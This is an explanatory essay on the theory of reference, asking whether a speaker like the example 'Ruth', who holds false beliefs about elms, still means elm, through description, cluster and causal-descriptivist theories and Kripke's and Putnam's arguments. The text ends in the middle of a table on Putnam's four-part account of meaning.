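# Whether false or incomplete beliefs about a kind defeat a speaker's meaning of its name

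## What would it mean for a mistaken belief to defeat a word's meaning?

The theory of reference, a part of the philosophy of language, studies how words attach to things in the world. Much of it concerns proper names such as "Aristotle", but the same question arises for general words such as "elm", "gold" and "arthritis", which stand for kinds of thing rather than particular things. Most people use these words while knowing little about what they stand for, and some of what they believe is false. Devitt recalls in *Reflections on Naming and Necessity* that until the 1970s every popular theory made a word's reference depend on descriptions its users associate with it. On these theories, a speaker whose descriptions are wrong enough is not talking about elms or gold at all. Saul Kripke, Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge argued against that result, and philosophers still disagree about how much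 error a word's meaning can survive.

### A speaker who is wrong about elms

Ruth grew up in a city and picked up the word "elm" from novels and other people's conversation. She knows that elms are trees. She thinks they are evergreens, which is false, since elms lose their leaves in autumn. Nor could she tell an elm from a beech if the two stood side by side, an inability to which Putnam confessed in a passage that deRosset (2022), in *Putnam*, quotes. One day Ruth tells a friend that elms keep their leaves all winter. Three verdicts on her remark are possible:

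- "Elm" means nothing when Ruth uses it. She has produced a familiar English sound, but it stands for no kind of tree, and her remark is not about any.
- "Elm" means some other kind when Ruth uses it, perhaps the holm oak, a broad-leaved tree that does stay green all winter. Her remark is then about holm oaks, and it is true.
- "Elm" means elm, and Ruth is wrong about elms. Her remark is false.

A mistaken belief defeats the meaning of Ruth's word if it makes the word stand for nothing or for something other than elms. If the word still means elm, the mistake has only led her to say something false about elms.

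The verdict affects whether Ruth and her friend disagree, as well as whether her sentence is true. Suppose the friend is a forester, who answers that elms are bare by December. He contradicts Ruth only if her word means elm. If it means holm oak, both are right, but they are talking about different trees. The verdict also determines what happens when Ruth believes him. If her word already meant elm, she has learned something about the trees she was talking about. Otherwise, her word has changed its meaning or gained one for the first time.

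### Kinds, reference and meaning

A kind term is a general word for a sort of thing or stuff. Many kind terms stand for natural kinds, whose members belong together because of what they are made of or how they came about, not because of a human purpose. Gold and elms are common examples. Weeds are not a natural kind, because plants are grouped as weeds when gardeners do not want them.

A natural kind need not have sharp boundaries. In *Indeterminacy and reference*, Raatikainen follows the philosopher Mario Gómez-Torrente in distinguishing ordinary kinds such as water from structural scientific kinds such as H2O, and allows that the ordinary ones may be somewhat blurry. That hardly affects Ruth's case, because neither a beech nor a holm oak is a borderline elm.

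Reference is the relation between a word and what it stands for in the world. The extension of a general word is everything it is true of, so the extension of "elm" is all elms. Theories disagree about what meaning is, but it is at least what a word contributes to what people say with it. Philosophers before Putnam commonly assumed that meaning determines extension, so that two words with the same meaning must be true of the same things. Expressions with the same extension can still differ in meaning, as "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" do if exactly the same creatures have hearts and kidneys. On the common assumption, a change in what "elm" is true of would show that its meaning had changed, which is why so much of the debate about meaning is about reference. deRosset notes an exception for words such as "I", which keep one meaning but refer to different people depending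 on who is speaking. "Elm" is not obviously a word of this kind.

Three questions about Ruth are easily confused but can have different answers: whether her word refers to elms, whether she knows what it means, and whether she has the concept of an elm. If a typist who has never met the word "elm" copies it from a botanist's manuscript, the word on the page refers to elms, but the typist does not know what it means. A French forester who knows no English but has worked among elms for thirty years, calling them *ormes*, has the concept but lacks the English word.

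In the sense relevant to Ruth, having the concept of an elm means being able to think about elms, such as by believing something about them or wondering whether one grows in the next street. When Putnam wrote that his concept of an elm was exactly the same as his concept of a beech, he instead meant the information he associated with each word. Ruth's concept in Putnam's sense is poor and partly false, but that leaves open whether she can think about elms.

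Philosophers also disagree about how much a speaker must know to count as knowing a word. Devitt points out that most apparently competent users of "elm" could neither give a description that fits only elms nor pick out an elm among other trees. He concludes that philosophers should stop assuming that competent users must know about a word's meaning.

### What the word refers to and what the speaker refers to

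People often talk about something that their words do not stand for. In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke describes two men who see someone in the distance and take him for Jones. One asks what Jones is doing, and the other answers that he is raking the leaves. The man is actually Smith. In some sense the two are referring to Smith, but "Jones" is still Jones's name, and they have misapplied it. Kripke calls what a name stands for its semantic referent, and holds that a speaker with suitable false beliefs may refer to something else.

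Kripke returned to this contrast in *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977). According to the course notes *Kripke on Donnellan*, he based it on the more familiar contrast between what words mean and what a person means by them. Someone who says "The cops are around the corner" may mean that it is time to leave, but the sentence means only that the police are around the corner.

Suppose Ruth points at a beech in the park and says, "That elm needs pruning." She is talking about the beech, and her friend will know which tree she means. It does not follow that "elm", as she uses it, is true of beeches. If the friend tells her what the tree is, she will most likely say she took it for an elm, and that reply makes sense only if she applied the word incorrectly. Misapplying a word is therefore weak evidence that it means a different kind.

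Ruth also wants to use "elm" as other people use it. Humpty Dumpty, by contrast, announces in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking Glass* that by "glory" he means a nice knock-down argument, and insists that a word means whatever he chooses. If Ruth's word fails to mean elm, that is because of what she believes, not because she chose to give it another meaning.

### The description theory

The description theory gives beliefs that power. In its simplest form, which Kripke attributes to the logicians Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, a name is short for a definite description. If "Joe Doakes" is short for "the man who corrupted Hadleyburg", then Joe Doakes is whoever corrupted Hadleyburg. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) breaks the account into two conditions. A speaker who refers to something with a name must think of it as the only thing that fits a certain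 description, and it must in fact be the only thing that fits. As Raatikainen observes in *Theories of Reference*, it is doubtful whether Frege or Russell held precisely this view, but many later philosophers who held it thought they were following them.

The theory carries over from names to kind terms with little change. Suppose Ruth thinks of elms as the tall, broad-leaved evergreens in her city's parks. If the holm oak is the only tree that fits, her word "elm" means holm oak. If no tree fits, or several do, it stands for nothing. It does not mean elm in any of these cases, because no elm is an evergreen. On the single-description form of the theory, one false element defeats the meaning if it is part of the description that fixes the reference.

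That view tolerates very little error, and by the 1950s philosophers wanted one that tolerated more. Ludwig Wittgenstein had asked how much of the Bible's account of Moses must prove false before we stop saying that he existed. In the version that became standard, John Searle and Peter Strawson proposed that a name is associated with a loose family of descriptions and refers to whatever satisfies enough of them. On this view, a historian can discover that Aristotle was not born in Stagira and still use his name to refer to him.

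Kripke restates this cluster theory as a vote. Take all the properties that the speaker believes the thing to have, and give each a weight according to its importance. He compares them to shareholders, some with more stock than others and some with no voting stock at all. A candidate's score is the total weight of the properties that it really has:

S(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + wₙφₙ(x)

Here φ₁ to φₙ are the properties, each counting 1 if x has it and 0 if not, and w₁ to wₙ are their weights. If exactly one candidate scores more than half of the total weight, it is the referent. Otherwise, the name does not refer.

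Ruth's case shows how the vote can turn out. Suppose she believes that elms grow in her city's parks, are tall, have broad leaves and are evergreen, and that the parks in fact contain elms, beeches and holm oaks. The weights below are invented for illustration.

| Ruth's beliefs and their weights | Score needed | Elm | Beech | Holm oak | What "elm" means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four beliefs, weight 1 each | more than 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | nothing: three kinds pass |
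| The same, but "evergreen" has weight 4 | more than 3.5 | 3 | 3 | 7 | holm oak |
| Weight 1 each, plus a fifth belief, that a fungus spread by beetles killed millions of them, with weight 5 | more than 4.5 | 8 | 3 | 4 | elm |

In the top row, Ruth's true beliefs easily outweigh her false one, but they do not help her because they are equally true of beeches. In the bottom row, her word keeps its meaning because she has a true belief that sets elms apart and carries enough weight. The cluster theory tolerates error only when the speaker has such a belief. Ruth, as first described, knows nothing that sets elms apart.

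One way to relax the condition is to pool the whole community's descriptions, so that the foresters' descriptions outweigh Ruth's. Zvolenszky (2012), in *Searle on Analyticity, Necessity, and Proper Names*, reads Strawson as having done this for the meaning of a name, while still requiring each speaker who uses and understands the name to have some identifying description of their own. Ruth would still have to meet that requirement, so the difficulty remains for her. Zvolenszky also argues that Searle treated the descriptions as presuppositions of using the name rather than as its definition, and so did not hold the cluster theory that textbooks attribute to him.

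Ruth cannot rely on the description "the tree that I call an elm" either. Kripke requires that the descriptions not depend on the reference they are supposed to explain, and this one depends on what Ruth already refers to as an elm. "The tree that botanists call an elm" is not circular in that way, and some later defenders of the theory adopted descriptions of this type.

Some philosophers think the descriptions a speaker associates with a word give its meaning, while others think they only determine what it refers to. On either view, false beliefs can change the word's reference. Kripke remarks that if someone's beliefs about Walter Scott turn out to fit Salvador Dalí much better than Scott, this theory implies that the person refers to Dalí when using the name "Walter Scott". It also implies that the name refers to nobody if the beliefs are true of nobody in particular.

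### Why the prediction was attractive

This consequence agrees with much ordinary practice, though it can look like a defect. If a man says that he keeps two elms in the kitchen drawer and stirs soup with them, people would naturally conclude that he has the wrong word for spoons, and hardly anyone would think he has wildly false beliefs about trees. People attribute a speaker's errors to false beliefs up to some point, beyond which they suspect that he means something different by the word. The description theory explains why there should be such a point.

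The description theory also explains how a word comes to refer to its object. When people are asked whom they mean by "Napoleon", they answer with facts that single him out, such as that he was emperor of the French and lost at Waterloo. Before arguing that speakers refer successfully with descriptions far too thin or false for the theory, Kripke conceded that Frege and Russell seemed to give the natural account of how names refer, and that John Stuart Mill, who held that names have no descriptive content, seemed to give none.

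The theory explains more if the descriptions supply the meaning as well. A gardener can be surprised to learn that gorse is furze because the two words can have different descriptions that turn out to fit one shrub. If each word simply meant the plant, there would be nothing to learn. The theory also explains how words that stand for nothing can have meaning. "There are no unicorns" makes sense because it denies that anything fits the description. On this version of the theory, it is therefore slightly too strong to say that Ruth's word means nothing. Like "unicorn", her word would have a descriptive meaning but no kind to stand for.

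Raatikainen adds that the theory is also a natural account of understanding, since on this theory knowing the description is knowing the meaning. Ruth's false belief therefore puts reference, meaning and understanding at risk together. Bianchi (2019) finds a deeper motive for the theory in the thought that speakers must have epistemic control over what they refer to. This is reasonable to want, because if nothing Ruth knows singles out elms, it is hard to see what makes her remark about elms and not about beeches.

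According to the rival view, semantic externalism, what a speaker's words refer to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Such facts might include which trees people first called elms and who Ruth got the word from. Because of these facts, her word could still refer to elms even though nothing she believes would make it do so.

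## Can a speaker mean a kind while believing mostly false things about it?

In lectures at Princeton in January 1970, Kripke argued that people refer all the time to things they cannot describe correctly. If he is right, defenders of the description theory cannot treat these cases as exceptions. He started with the names of people and then extended the argument to kinds such as gold and tigers.

### Ignorance and error about people

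An ordinary person asked about Richard Feynman may answer that he was a physicist or something. This speaker does not think Feynman was the only physicist, and might have trouble telling him from his contemporary Murray Gell-Mann. Kripke holds that the speaker still uses "Feynman" as a name for Feynman. People who know only that Cicero was a famous Roman orator can likewise refer to Cicero.

Some speakers have a description that fits only one person, but it relies on another name. They say that Einstein discovered the theory of relativity, but can identify that theory only as Einstein's. Soames gives a similar circular example in *Fruits of the Causal Theory of Reference*. The only thing a speaker knows about either man may be that Cicero denounced Catiline. Without the names, this speaker knows only that one Roman denounced another, which probably happened more than once.

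Other speakers have a usable description that is false. Many people believe that Giuseppe Peano discovered the axioms for the natural numbers that now bear his name. Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind discovered them first, and that Peano credited him in a footnote that later readers ignored. If "Peano" refers to whoever fits the belief, these people have been talking about Dedekind all along. Kripke thinks they have not, and he gives several more examples:

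| Name | What many speakers believe | Who fits the belief | Who the name refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feynman | He was a physicist | Many people | Feynman |
| Peano | He discovered the axioms | Dedekind | Peano |
| Columbus | He was the first to realise that the earth is round | Some ancient Greek | Columbus |
| Einstein | He invented the atomic bomb | Possibly nobody | Einstein |
| Jonah | A big fish swallowed him, and he preached at Nineveh | Nobody | A Hebrew prophet who, according to biblical scholars, really lived |

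The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. If the description theory is true, a speaker's name for someone refers to the one person who fits most of what the speaker believes, with important beliefs counting for more. If no one person does, it refers to nobody.
2. Many speakers refer to Feynman by "Feynman", although nothing they believe about him singles anyone out.
3. Many speakers refer to Peano by "Peano", although what they believe about him is true of somebody else. Others refer to Jonah, although what they believe about him is true of nobody.
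4. Therefore, the description theory is false.

Either ignorance or error alone would be enough to reach the conclusion. The Peano case counts against the theory in two ways, because the name "Peano" refers to Peano, who doesn't fit the description, and not to Dedekind, who does.

The argument depends on judgements about whom people are talking about, but there is a reason to trust those judgements. "Peano discovered the axioms" is a mistake that a historian can correct, and the correction makes sense only if the people who made it were already talking about Peano. If "Peano" referred to whoever discovered the axioms, the sentence would be trivially true.

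Kripke accepts that descriptions sometimes fix a name's reference. The London police used "Jack the Ripper" for whoever had committed a certain series of murders. The astronomer Leverrier may have named Neptune before anyone had seen it, as the planet disturbing the orbits of certain others. But Kripke claims that most names do not get their reference this way.

### The invented case and the everyday ones

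The logician Kurt Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which is roughly that no consistent set of axioms of the usual sort proves every truth about the whole numbers. In his most famous example, Kripke imagines that a man named Schmidt actually did the work, and that his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and received the credit. On the description theory, someone who has heard only that Gödel proved the theorem would then refer to Schmidt by "Gödel", which Kripke thinks is plainly wrong.

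A person who is wrong about who discovered Peano's axioms may have other, true beliefs about Peano, and a cluster theorist can hope that these outweigh the mistake. In the invented Gödel story, the speaker can state the theorem without mentioning Gödel, but their only belief about Gödel is the mistaken one that he proved it, so the cluster theorist has no other beliefs to appeal to.

Devitt thinks that everyday cases matter much more than the Gödel story. People really do believe that Einstein invented the bomb, so nobody has to imagine how they would talk in a strange situation. Such cases are also easy to find. Devitt takes one from Keith Donnellan, who published a similar argument in 1972. A child whose parents wake him during a party meets a guest called Tom, and later tells them that Tom is a nice man. The child has no description that fits only Tom and might not recognise him again,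 but he is talking about Tom. Anyone who denied this would have to say that many everyday names fail to stand for what they should, and Devitt knows of no philosopher who has said so. The argument would therefore still hold if the Gödel story failed, although critics who survey ordinary speakers have concentrated on that story.

The Gödel story is also less clear-cut than the everyday cases. Soames points out that when people discuss why Gödel made one move rather than another in the proof, it can be natural to take them to mean Schmidt. Kripke had already considered a similar suggestion and compared it to the case of the man raking leaves, in which speakers refer to someone their words do not name. People who learned the truth about the proof would withdraw what they had said about Gödel.

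### Gold, tigers and cats

Immanuel Kant wrote that he needed no experience beyond his concept of gold to know that gold is a yellow metal. In his third lecture, Kripke asks whether people could discover that gold is not yellow. He imagines that peculiar atmospheric conditions around the gold mines of South Africa and Russia make gold look yellow when it is really blue. If people discovered this, the newspapers would announce that gold had turned out to be blue, not that gold does not exist.

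Kripke treats tigers in the same way. A dictionary described a tiger as a large, four-footed, meat-eating cat, tawny yellow with blackish stripes and a white belly. The philosopher Paul Ziff had observed that "a three-legged tiger" is not a contradiction, so having four legs cannot be part of what "tiger" means. Kripke goes further and supposes that the whole species has three legs and that an optical illusion deceived the explorers who first described it. If people discovered the error, they would conclude that tigers have three legs, not that there are no tigers.

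A thing can also fit the description without belonging to the kind. If explorers found animals that looked just like tigers but were reptiles inside, people would say that these were not tigers. A real example is iron pyrites, or fool's gold, which looks like gold to an untrained eye but is a different substance. Gray (2006), in *Natural phenomenon terms*, pairs it with white gold, which lacks the yellow colour but is still a form of gold. White gold is a less clear example than pyrites, however, because it is an alloy.

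In *It Ain't Necessarily So* (1962), Putnam had described a more extreme case, in which cats turn out to be robots. Kripke adds a version in which they are demons planted by a magician. He agrees with Putnam that people would then say that cats are not animals after all, rather than that there are no cats. Few beliefs about cats seem safer than the belief that they are animals. If even this belief could prove false, being an animal is not part of a description that something must fit for "cat" to apply to it.

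Kripke holds that people could have discovered that cats are not animals, but also that cats are necessarily animals. The first claim is about what people could find out, and it is easily confused with the second, which is about what cats could have been. The meaning of "cat" does not rule out the discovery. But given that cats are in fact animals, a world that contained cat-like demons instead would have no cats.

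The dissertation *Could Cats Turn Out to Be Robots?* (1990) asks in what sense cats might turn out to be robots, given that people know they are not. Kripke answers a similar question about gold by saying that the evidence does not justify the kind of certainty that needs no evidence. Likewise, someone with exactly the same evidence about cats could have been surrounded by robots that looked like cats. That possibility is enough for Kripke's argument, because if "animal" were part of the description that gave the meaning of "cat", speakers could rule out the discovery that cats are robots just by thinking about the word.

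### How much of the argument carries over

The gold case counts against the view that yellowness is part of the definition of gold, but not against the cluster theory. People in the case are wrong only about gold's colour, and the cluster theory was designed to tolerate an error of that size. If they are right that gold is heavy, soft and slow to tarnish, gold can still fit enough of their beliefs to be what they mean by "gold".

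Kripke also makes the stronger claim that tigers might turn out to have none of the properties by which people originally identified them, such as being four-footed, tawny and carnivorous. If he is right, speakers can mean a kind even when most of what they believe about it is false, which the cluster theory cannot accommodate. This claim is harder to judge than the one about gold, because nobody has come across a real case like it.

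The claim is believable partly because the story still contains the animals that people have been calling tigers. Kripke says that the original concept of a cat was of a kind that people could identify by paradigm instances. If the explorers had only seen shadows and repeated rumours, people would probably conclude that there were no tigers. The story therefore shows that a description of how tigers look and behave does not tie the word to them, though another description might, such as "the kind to which those animals belong".

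The kind cases also differ from the Peano case in who is mistaken. Historians know the truth about Peano's axioms, but in the gold story everyone is wrong about gold's colour, so pooling the community's beliefs would not help. The gold story also differs from the Feynman case, in which the speaker knows less than other people. Devitt thinks Kripke's arguments about kinds are mostly of a different type, which he and Kim Sterelny call "Unwanted Necessity". If "Aristotle" were short for "the teacher of Alexander", it would be a necessary truth that Aristotle taught Alexander, but he might never have gone into teaching. The corresponding argument about gold would be that it might not have been yellow.

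Kripke uses the gold, tiger and cat cases to reject the idea that people could know truths such as "cats are animals" just by understanding the words. After presenting the cases, he remarks that he has so far been talking only about what people could find out. He then allows that gold is necessarily yellow to the extent that its colour follows from its atomic structure, and he thinks that cats are necessarily animals, so he cannot be objecting that the description theory makes these truths necessary. The cases are arguments from error, but they describe errors people could have made, whereas many people really are wrong about Peano.

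Soames thinks the most telling arguments about kind terms come from speakers' ignorance and error. He lists words he uses routinely without being able to give a description that fits only the kind, including "bauxite", "tungsten", "obsidian", "wildebeest" and "pulsar". Devitt cites "elm" as an example and agrees that description theories of many natural kind terms fail. His classification is therefore a point about Kripke's reasoning, not a defence of those theories.

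Everyday cases of massive error are harder to find. Kripke mentions people who thought that whales were fish, and says that the biologist who denied it was correcting them, not giving "whale" a new meaning. But those people knew that whales were huge, lived in the sea and came up to breathe, so a cluster theorist can explain why they were talking about whales. Everyday cases involving kinds therefore support the argument from ignorance better than the argument from error. Ruth's case needs only the argument from ignorance, because nothing she believes distinguishes elms from beeches.

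The argument does not cover every general word. Devitt allows that perhaps all competent users of "bachelor" do know that bachelors are unmarried men. Gray argues that "light", one of Kripke's examples, is also an exception. Physicists discovered that visible light is part of a continuous spectrum that includes radio waves and X-rays, with no natural boundary between it and the rest. If "light" referred to everything with the same underlying nature, it would apply to radio waves. Scientists instead reserve the word for the range that people can see, so a description such as "what affects our eyes" still governs its use. Gray accepts that gold is different, because its underlying nature distinguishes it from substances that look like it. The argument from hidden natures works only where there is such a boundary.

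### Whether the community's descriptions could do the work

A description theorist might look for a description that is harder to get wrong, and say that people use "Gödel" for the man to whom most people attribute the proof, whoever really discovered it. Kripke replies that if most people now correctly credit Dedekind with the axioms, a speaker who still credits Peano would, on this proposal, refer to Dedekind when using the name "Peano". He also objects that the proposal is circular. People can attribute the proof to Gödel only if they can already refer to him, so their attributing it to him cannot explain how the name refers to him.

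Chen (2013), in *Kripke's Semantic Argument against Descriptivism Reconsidered*, defends a communal theory and rejects Kripke's argument altogether. He agrees that descriptions do not supply necessary and sufficient conditions for being a name's referent, but denies that description theorists ever had to claim they do. He also accuses Kripke of treating reference as a relation between words and the world, with no role for the community's understanding. In Chen's view, a name's meaning is the collection of descriptions that the community accepts. On this view, the meaning of "Peano" depends on what the community acknowledges about Peano rather than on what he actually did.

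Chen applies this to the Gödel story. As long as the community believes that Gödel found the proof, "the man who discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic" designates Gödel, not Schmidt. If good evidence persuaded people otherwise, they would detach that description from "Gödel" and perhaps replace it with one about a notorious man who stole Schmidt's proof.

The communal theory handles the Feynman case well, because an ignorant speaker can rely on what other people accept. Its treatment of Gödel is less convincing, because in Kripke's story it implies that the man who discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic did not discover it. Another difficulty is that the old and new descriptions are both supposed to be about Gödel, so something has to keep his name attached to him while the descriptions change. Chen traces names back to an initial naming and a causal chain of speakers. But if that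 chain can keep the name attached to Gödel, as Kripke said it did, the descriptions are not needed for that purpose.

### Causal descriptivism

The strongest reply to Kripke, causal descriptivism, takes its description from the causal theory itself. The philosophers David Lewis, Frederick Kroon and Frank Jackson proposed versions of it. On this view, according to Devitt, a speaker associates a name with a description of the form "the entity standing in relation R to my current use of this name". R is the relation that, according to the causal theory, connects a name to its referent, such as a chain of speakers leading back to the name's first users. Lewis, whom Soames quotes, thought that Kripke had refuted only theories whose descriptions concerned famous deeds and other distinctive peculiarities.

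Ruth's description would be something like "the kind that stands in relation R to my current use of 'elm'". Only elms fit it, whatever she believes about their leaves. Causal descriptivists can therefore agree with Kripke that her word means elm. They disagree with him about why, because they think she knows something that singles out elms.

Kripke credits Robert Nozick with a quick argument that a suitable description must exist. If a correct theory of reference states the conditions something must meet to be a name's referent, then only the referent meets those conditions, so they provide a description of it. Kripke replies that he has not offered a theory that states such conditions without using the notion of reference, and that the description would in any case be completely different from those that Frege, Russell and Searle had in mind. Even if such a description exists, it does not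 follow that speakers associate it with the name, or that their doing so gives the name its reference.

Devitt objects that causal descriptivism, which was supposed to avoid the problem of ignorance, creates another one by requiring knowledge that speakers don't have. Every competent user of a name would have to know that the name stands in relation R to its referent, but he argues that even causal theorists should not claim to have discovered exactly what R is.

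According to Soames, Jackson answers that speakers know the description implicitly. If people hear enough detail about an imaginary situation, they can say which stuff in it, if any, counts as water. Kripke relied on this ability when he asked his audience about Gödel and Schmidt. Jackson infers that something in speakers' minds guides their answers, and he identifies the description with the pattern in those answers, even if nobody can state it. Similarly, people can recognise an ungrammatical sentence without being able to state the rule it breaks.

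Soames raises several objections to this answer. He argues that one counterexample is enough to refute a proposed description, so Kripke did not have to assume that speakers can judge every possible case. He also argues that competent speakers may well disagree about what a word refers to when a speaker's intentions conflict. He adds that no one has shown how to combine the separate judgements into a single description without using other names and kind terms, whose own reference would need explaining. Soames also thinks that Jackson confuses what a word means with how it came to have that meaning, and that its present users do not need to know how it did. Devitt reports that in 2020 Jackson was still unimpressed by the objection from ignorance.

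Devitt's other objection would apply even if speakers did have the knowledge. Suppose Ruth associates the description with "elm" and elms fit it. Elms then stand in relation R to her use of the word. But if the causal theory is right, R alone is enough to make the word refer to elms, so the description isn't needed to fix the reference. Soames makes a related point about descriptions that mention reference, such as "the referent of the earlier uses from which mine inherits its reference". Such a description fits the right thing only because some other process has already given the word its reference.

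A description in people's heads may help them work out what a word refers to without making the word refer to it, just as a story about a family can help them work out who is whose grandmother without making anyone a grandmother. A descriptivist could answer that reference, unlike being a grandmother, depends on what people do with words, and that something about speakers has to determine which causal relation counts. This answer has some force, since Kripke himself notes that a causal chain may connect "Santa Claus" to a historical saint, although children who use the name probably do not refer to him.

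It does not follow that speakers need a description of the right relation. They may only need to use the word as other people do, and they can do that, as Ruth already does, without any view about what makes the word refer.

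## Can a speaker mean a kind without being able to recognise it?

In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Putnam argued that "elm" was true of all elms and nothing else even when he used it, although he could not recognise an elm. If he was right, speakers like Ruth, who cannot recognise elms either, can still mean elm by the word. This counts against replacing the description theory with the view that "elm" means elm only for speakers who can recognise elms. That view allows for the fact that people often recognise things they cannot describe. Most people recognise the smell of coffee, for example, but hardly anyone could describe it in words that fit nothing else.

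### Elms, metals and water

Putnam challenges two assumptions that he found in nearly every earlier theory of meaning: that knowing what a word means is a matter of being in a certain psychological state, and that a word's meaning determines its extension. He understands psychological states narrowly, as states a person could be in even if nobody else existed. Pain is a narrow state, but being jealous of a neighbour is not, since it requires a neighbour. Together, the assumptions imply that if two people are in exactly the same narrow state, any word they share has the same extension for both. A single counterexample would show that the assumptions cannot both be true.

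The elm case comes from ordinary life. Putnam thought of both elms and beeches as common deciduous trees, yet "elm" as he used it was true of elms, and "beech" was true of beeches. If the information he associated with each word had fixed its extension, the two words would have been true of the same trees. So the information does not fix the extension, but the case does not refute the pair of assumptions. Putnam grants that knowing the meaning of one word is a different state from knowing the meaning of another, and "elm" and "beech" are different words. A stubborn opponent could claim that the difference between these states explains the difference in extension.

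To answer the opponent, Putnam compares two speakers who use the same word on different planets. He imagines Twin Earth, which is almost exactly like Earth and where people speak English, but with the names "aluminium" and "molybdenum" switched. Pots and pans there are made of molybdenum, which is as common as aluminium is here. Putnam had acquired the word "molybdenum" without knowing whether anyone could really make pans out of it, but he supposes that only a metallurgist could tell such pans from aluminium ones. Oscar, who lives on Earth, and his duplicate on Twin Earth know no metallurgy, and they may be in the same state when they say "aluminium". Yet Oscar's word is true of aluminium, and his duplicate's is true of molybdenum.

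The Twin Earth argument also applies to trees. If Twin Earth's speakers call beeches "elms", then Putnam's molecule-for-molecule duplicate there means beech by "elm", while Putnam means elm. An opponent can't explain this difference in meaning by a difference in the two men's heads, because there is none.

In these stories, metallurgists and foresters could still tell the kinds apart, but Putnam's most famous case has no such experts. The liquid in the lakes of Twin Earth looks and tastes like water but has a long chemical formula, which he abbreviates as XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew the chemistry or could have distinguished the two liquids. Putnam claims that "water" was nevertheless true only of H2O when Oscar used it on Earth, and only of XYZ when his counterpart used it on Twin Earth. It would have taken their scientists about fifty years to discover that the two men understood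 the word differently.

Oscar could not have an exact physical duplicate on a planet without water, because a human body is mostly water. This is a small flaw in the water story, since Putnam needs only the two men's thoughts and experiences to match. The metal and tree cases do not have this problem.

### How a word can go beyond everyone's knowledge

In 1750, nobody could distinguish H2O from XYZ. Putnam explains how a speaker's word "water" could still apply to only one of them by considering how people teach the word. Someone points to a glass and says, "This liquid is water." The teacher assumes that the liquid in the glass is the same as most of what other speakers have called water. If the glass turns out to contain gin, the teacher withdraws the lesson. Otherwise, something is water if and only if it is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass.

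People may need extensive scientific research to discover whether two samples are the same liquid. If someone had brought Oscar a bottle of XYZ, he would have called it water, but he would have been wrong, because it is not the same liquid as the local samples. Putnam compares "water" with "I" and "here", and says it has an unnoticed indexical component, meaning that what it applies to depends partly on what is actually in the speaker's surroundings.

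One objection is that in 1750 "water" applied to whatever passed the tests of the day. XYZ would then have been water at the time, and chemists would later have changed the word's meaning. Putnam replies with a piece of metal that Archimedes could not have distinguished from gold but that a modern chemist can. Had Archimedes watched the chemist, he might have seen the piece separate into two metals when melted, unlike everything else he called gold. Putnam thinks Archimedes would then have begun to doubt that it was gold, and would have agreed that it was not once he learned that its structure was different. He would have been correcting his own mistake rather than adopting a new meaning. This reply relies on a guess about what Archimedes would have said. Putnam concedes that nobody can be certain how ancient Greek words worked, but he sees no serious doubt about present-day English.

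The reply is strongest where speakers care about hidden structure and their samples share one. Putnam allows that two liquids count as the same if they share important physical properties, and that which properties are important depends on people's interests. In some contexts only chemically pure water counts as water, while in others the contents of Lake Michigan do. The word "jade" applies to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with quite different compositions but similar textures. If H2O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, there would likewise have been two kinds of water. If the local samples had shared only their appearance, appearance would have determined what counted as water.

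### The division of linguistic labour

Ruth has an advantage over Oscar, because some people can tell elms from beeches. Putnam thinks that speakers could hardly use words such as "elm" if nobody could recognise elms, but that most speakers don't need to be able to do so themselves. In his example of gold, some people wear gold rings, others sell them, and others test whether a ring is really gold. The wearers need the word because they want their rings to be gold and not just look it, but they can ask a tester when they are in doubt. Putnam had already concluded in *Meaning and reference* (1973) that a speaker can acquire a term without learning how to recognise what it applies to.

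He calls this arrangement the division of linguistic labour and conjectures that it is universal. His hypothesis is that every linguistic community has at least some terms that meet two conditions:

- Only some of the speakers who acquire the term know its criteria, such as how to recognise the things it applies to.
- The other speakers' use of the term depends on structured co-operation with those who know.

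The hypothesis does not cover every word. Putnam thinks "chair" involves no such division, and that "water" involved none before the rise of chemistry. Every adult can now recognise water under normal conditions, but only a few can distinguish it from liquids that look the same. Putnam compares words that involve this division to a steamship, which takes a crew to operate, rather than a hammer, which one person can use.

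Co-operation explains why Ruth's use of "elm" is not arbitrary. In *Kind Words and Understanding*, Platts reads Putnam as holding that a speaker who cannot define a kind is justified in applying its name because she could take any disputed case to an expert. Such a speaker might otherwise seem to have no justification, even in easy cases.

Relying on experts also differs from using a word vaguely. If "elm" were vague as Ruth uses it, it would apply to both elms and beeches, or both would be borderline cases. Putnam denies this, because the community fixes the word's extension and its experts can tell the trees apart. For the same reason, a linguist who wants to know which of the Greek words *oxya* and *ptelea* means elm has to ask a Greek who can tell elms from beeches, not one who knows as little about trees as Ruth does.

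Foresters identify elms on Ruth's behalf, but whether they have identified a particular tree correctly depends on the tree, not on what they call it. Even experts can be wrong, as in the water case, where the best judges of water in 1750 would have mistaken XYZ for water. Burge (2013), in *Some Remarks on Putnam's Contributions to Semantics*, credits Putnam with sharply distinguishing the identification of natural kinds from the determination of their more fundamental natures.

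Platts also points out that the division of labour and the indexical component are independent. Legal experts show that there can be a division of labour without an indexical component, since their expertise does not concern the hidden nature of any samples. Conversely, in a community of only expert physicists, nobody would depend on others to recognise gold, but "gold" would still apply to whatever shared the nature of their samples.

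Two mistakes in Putnam's essay illustrate his view better than an imaginary planet does. He writes that chemically pure gold is nearly white and that jewellery looks yellow because it contains copper, but pure gold is yellow. He also offers "heather" and "gorse" as exact synonyms, although the words name different shrubs. On his own theory, his "gorse" was still true of gorse and his "heather" of heather, so what he wrote about them was false. A gardener would surely correct him on those grounds rather than suppose that he was using the words in a private sense.

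### What counts as the meaning of "elm"

Putnam proposes that a description of a word's meaning should have at least four parts, only one of which is its extension. Of the others, the syntactic markers give the word's grammatical type. The semantic markers put what it stands for into a broad category, such as animal or period of time, that people would hardly ever revise. The stereotype is the conventional idea of a typical member of the kind, which may be inaccurate.

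Putnam fills in the scheme only for "water". The entries for "elm" and "beech" below follow his remark that the stereotype of an elm is just that of a common deciduous tree.

| Word | Syntactic markers | Semantic markers | Stereotype | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Water" on Earth | mass noun, concrete | natural kind, liquid | colourless, transparent, tasteless, thirst-quenching | H2O, give or take impurities |
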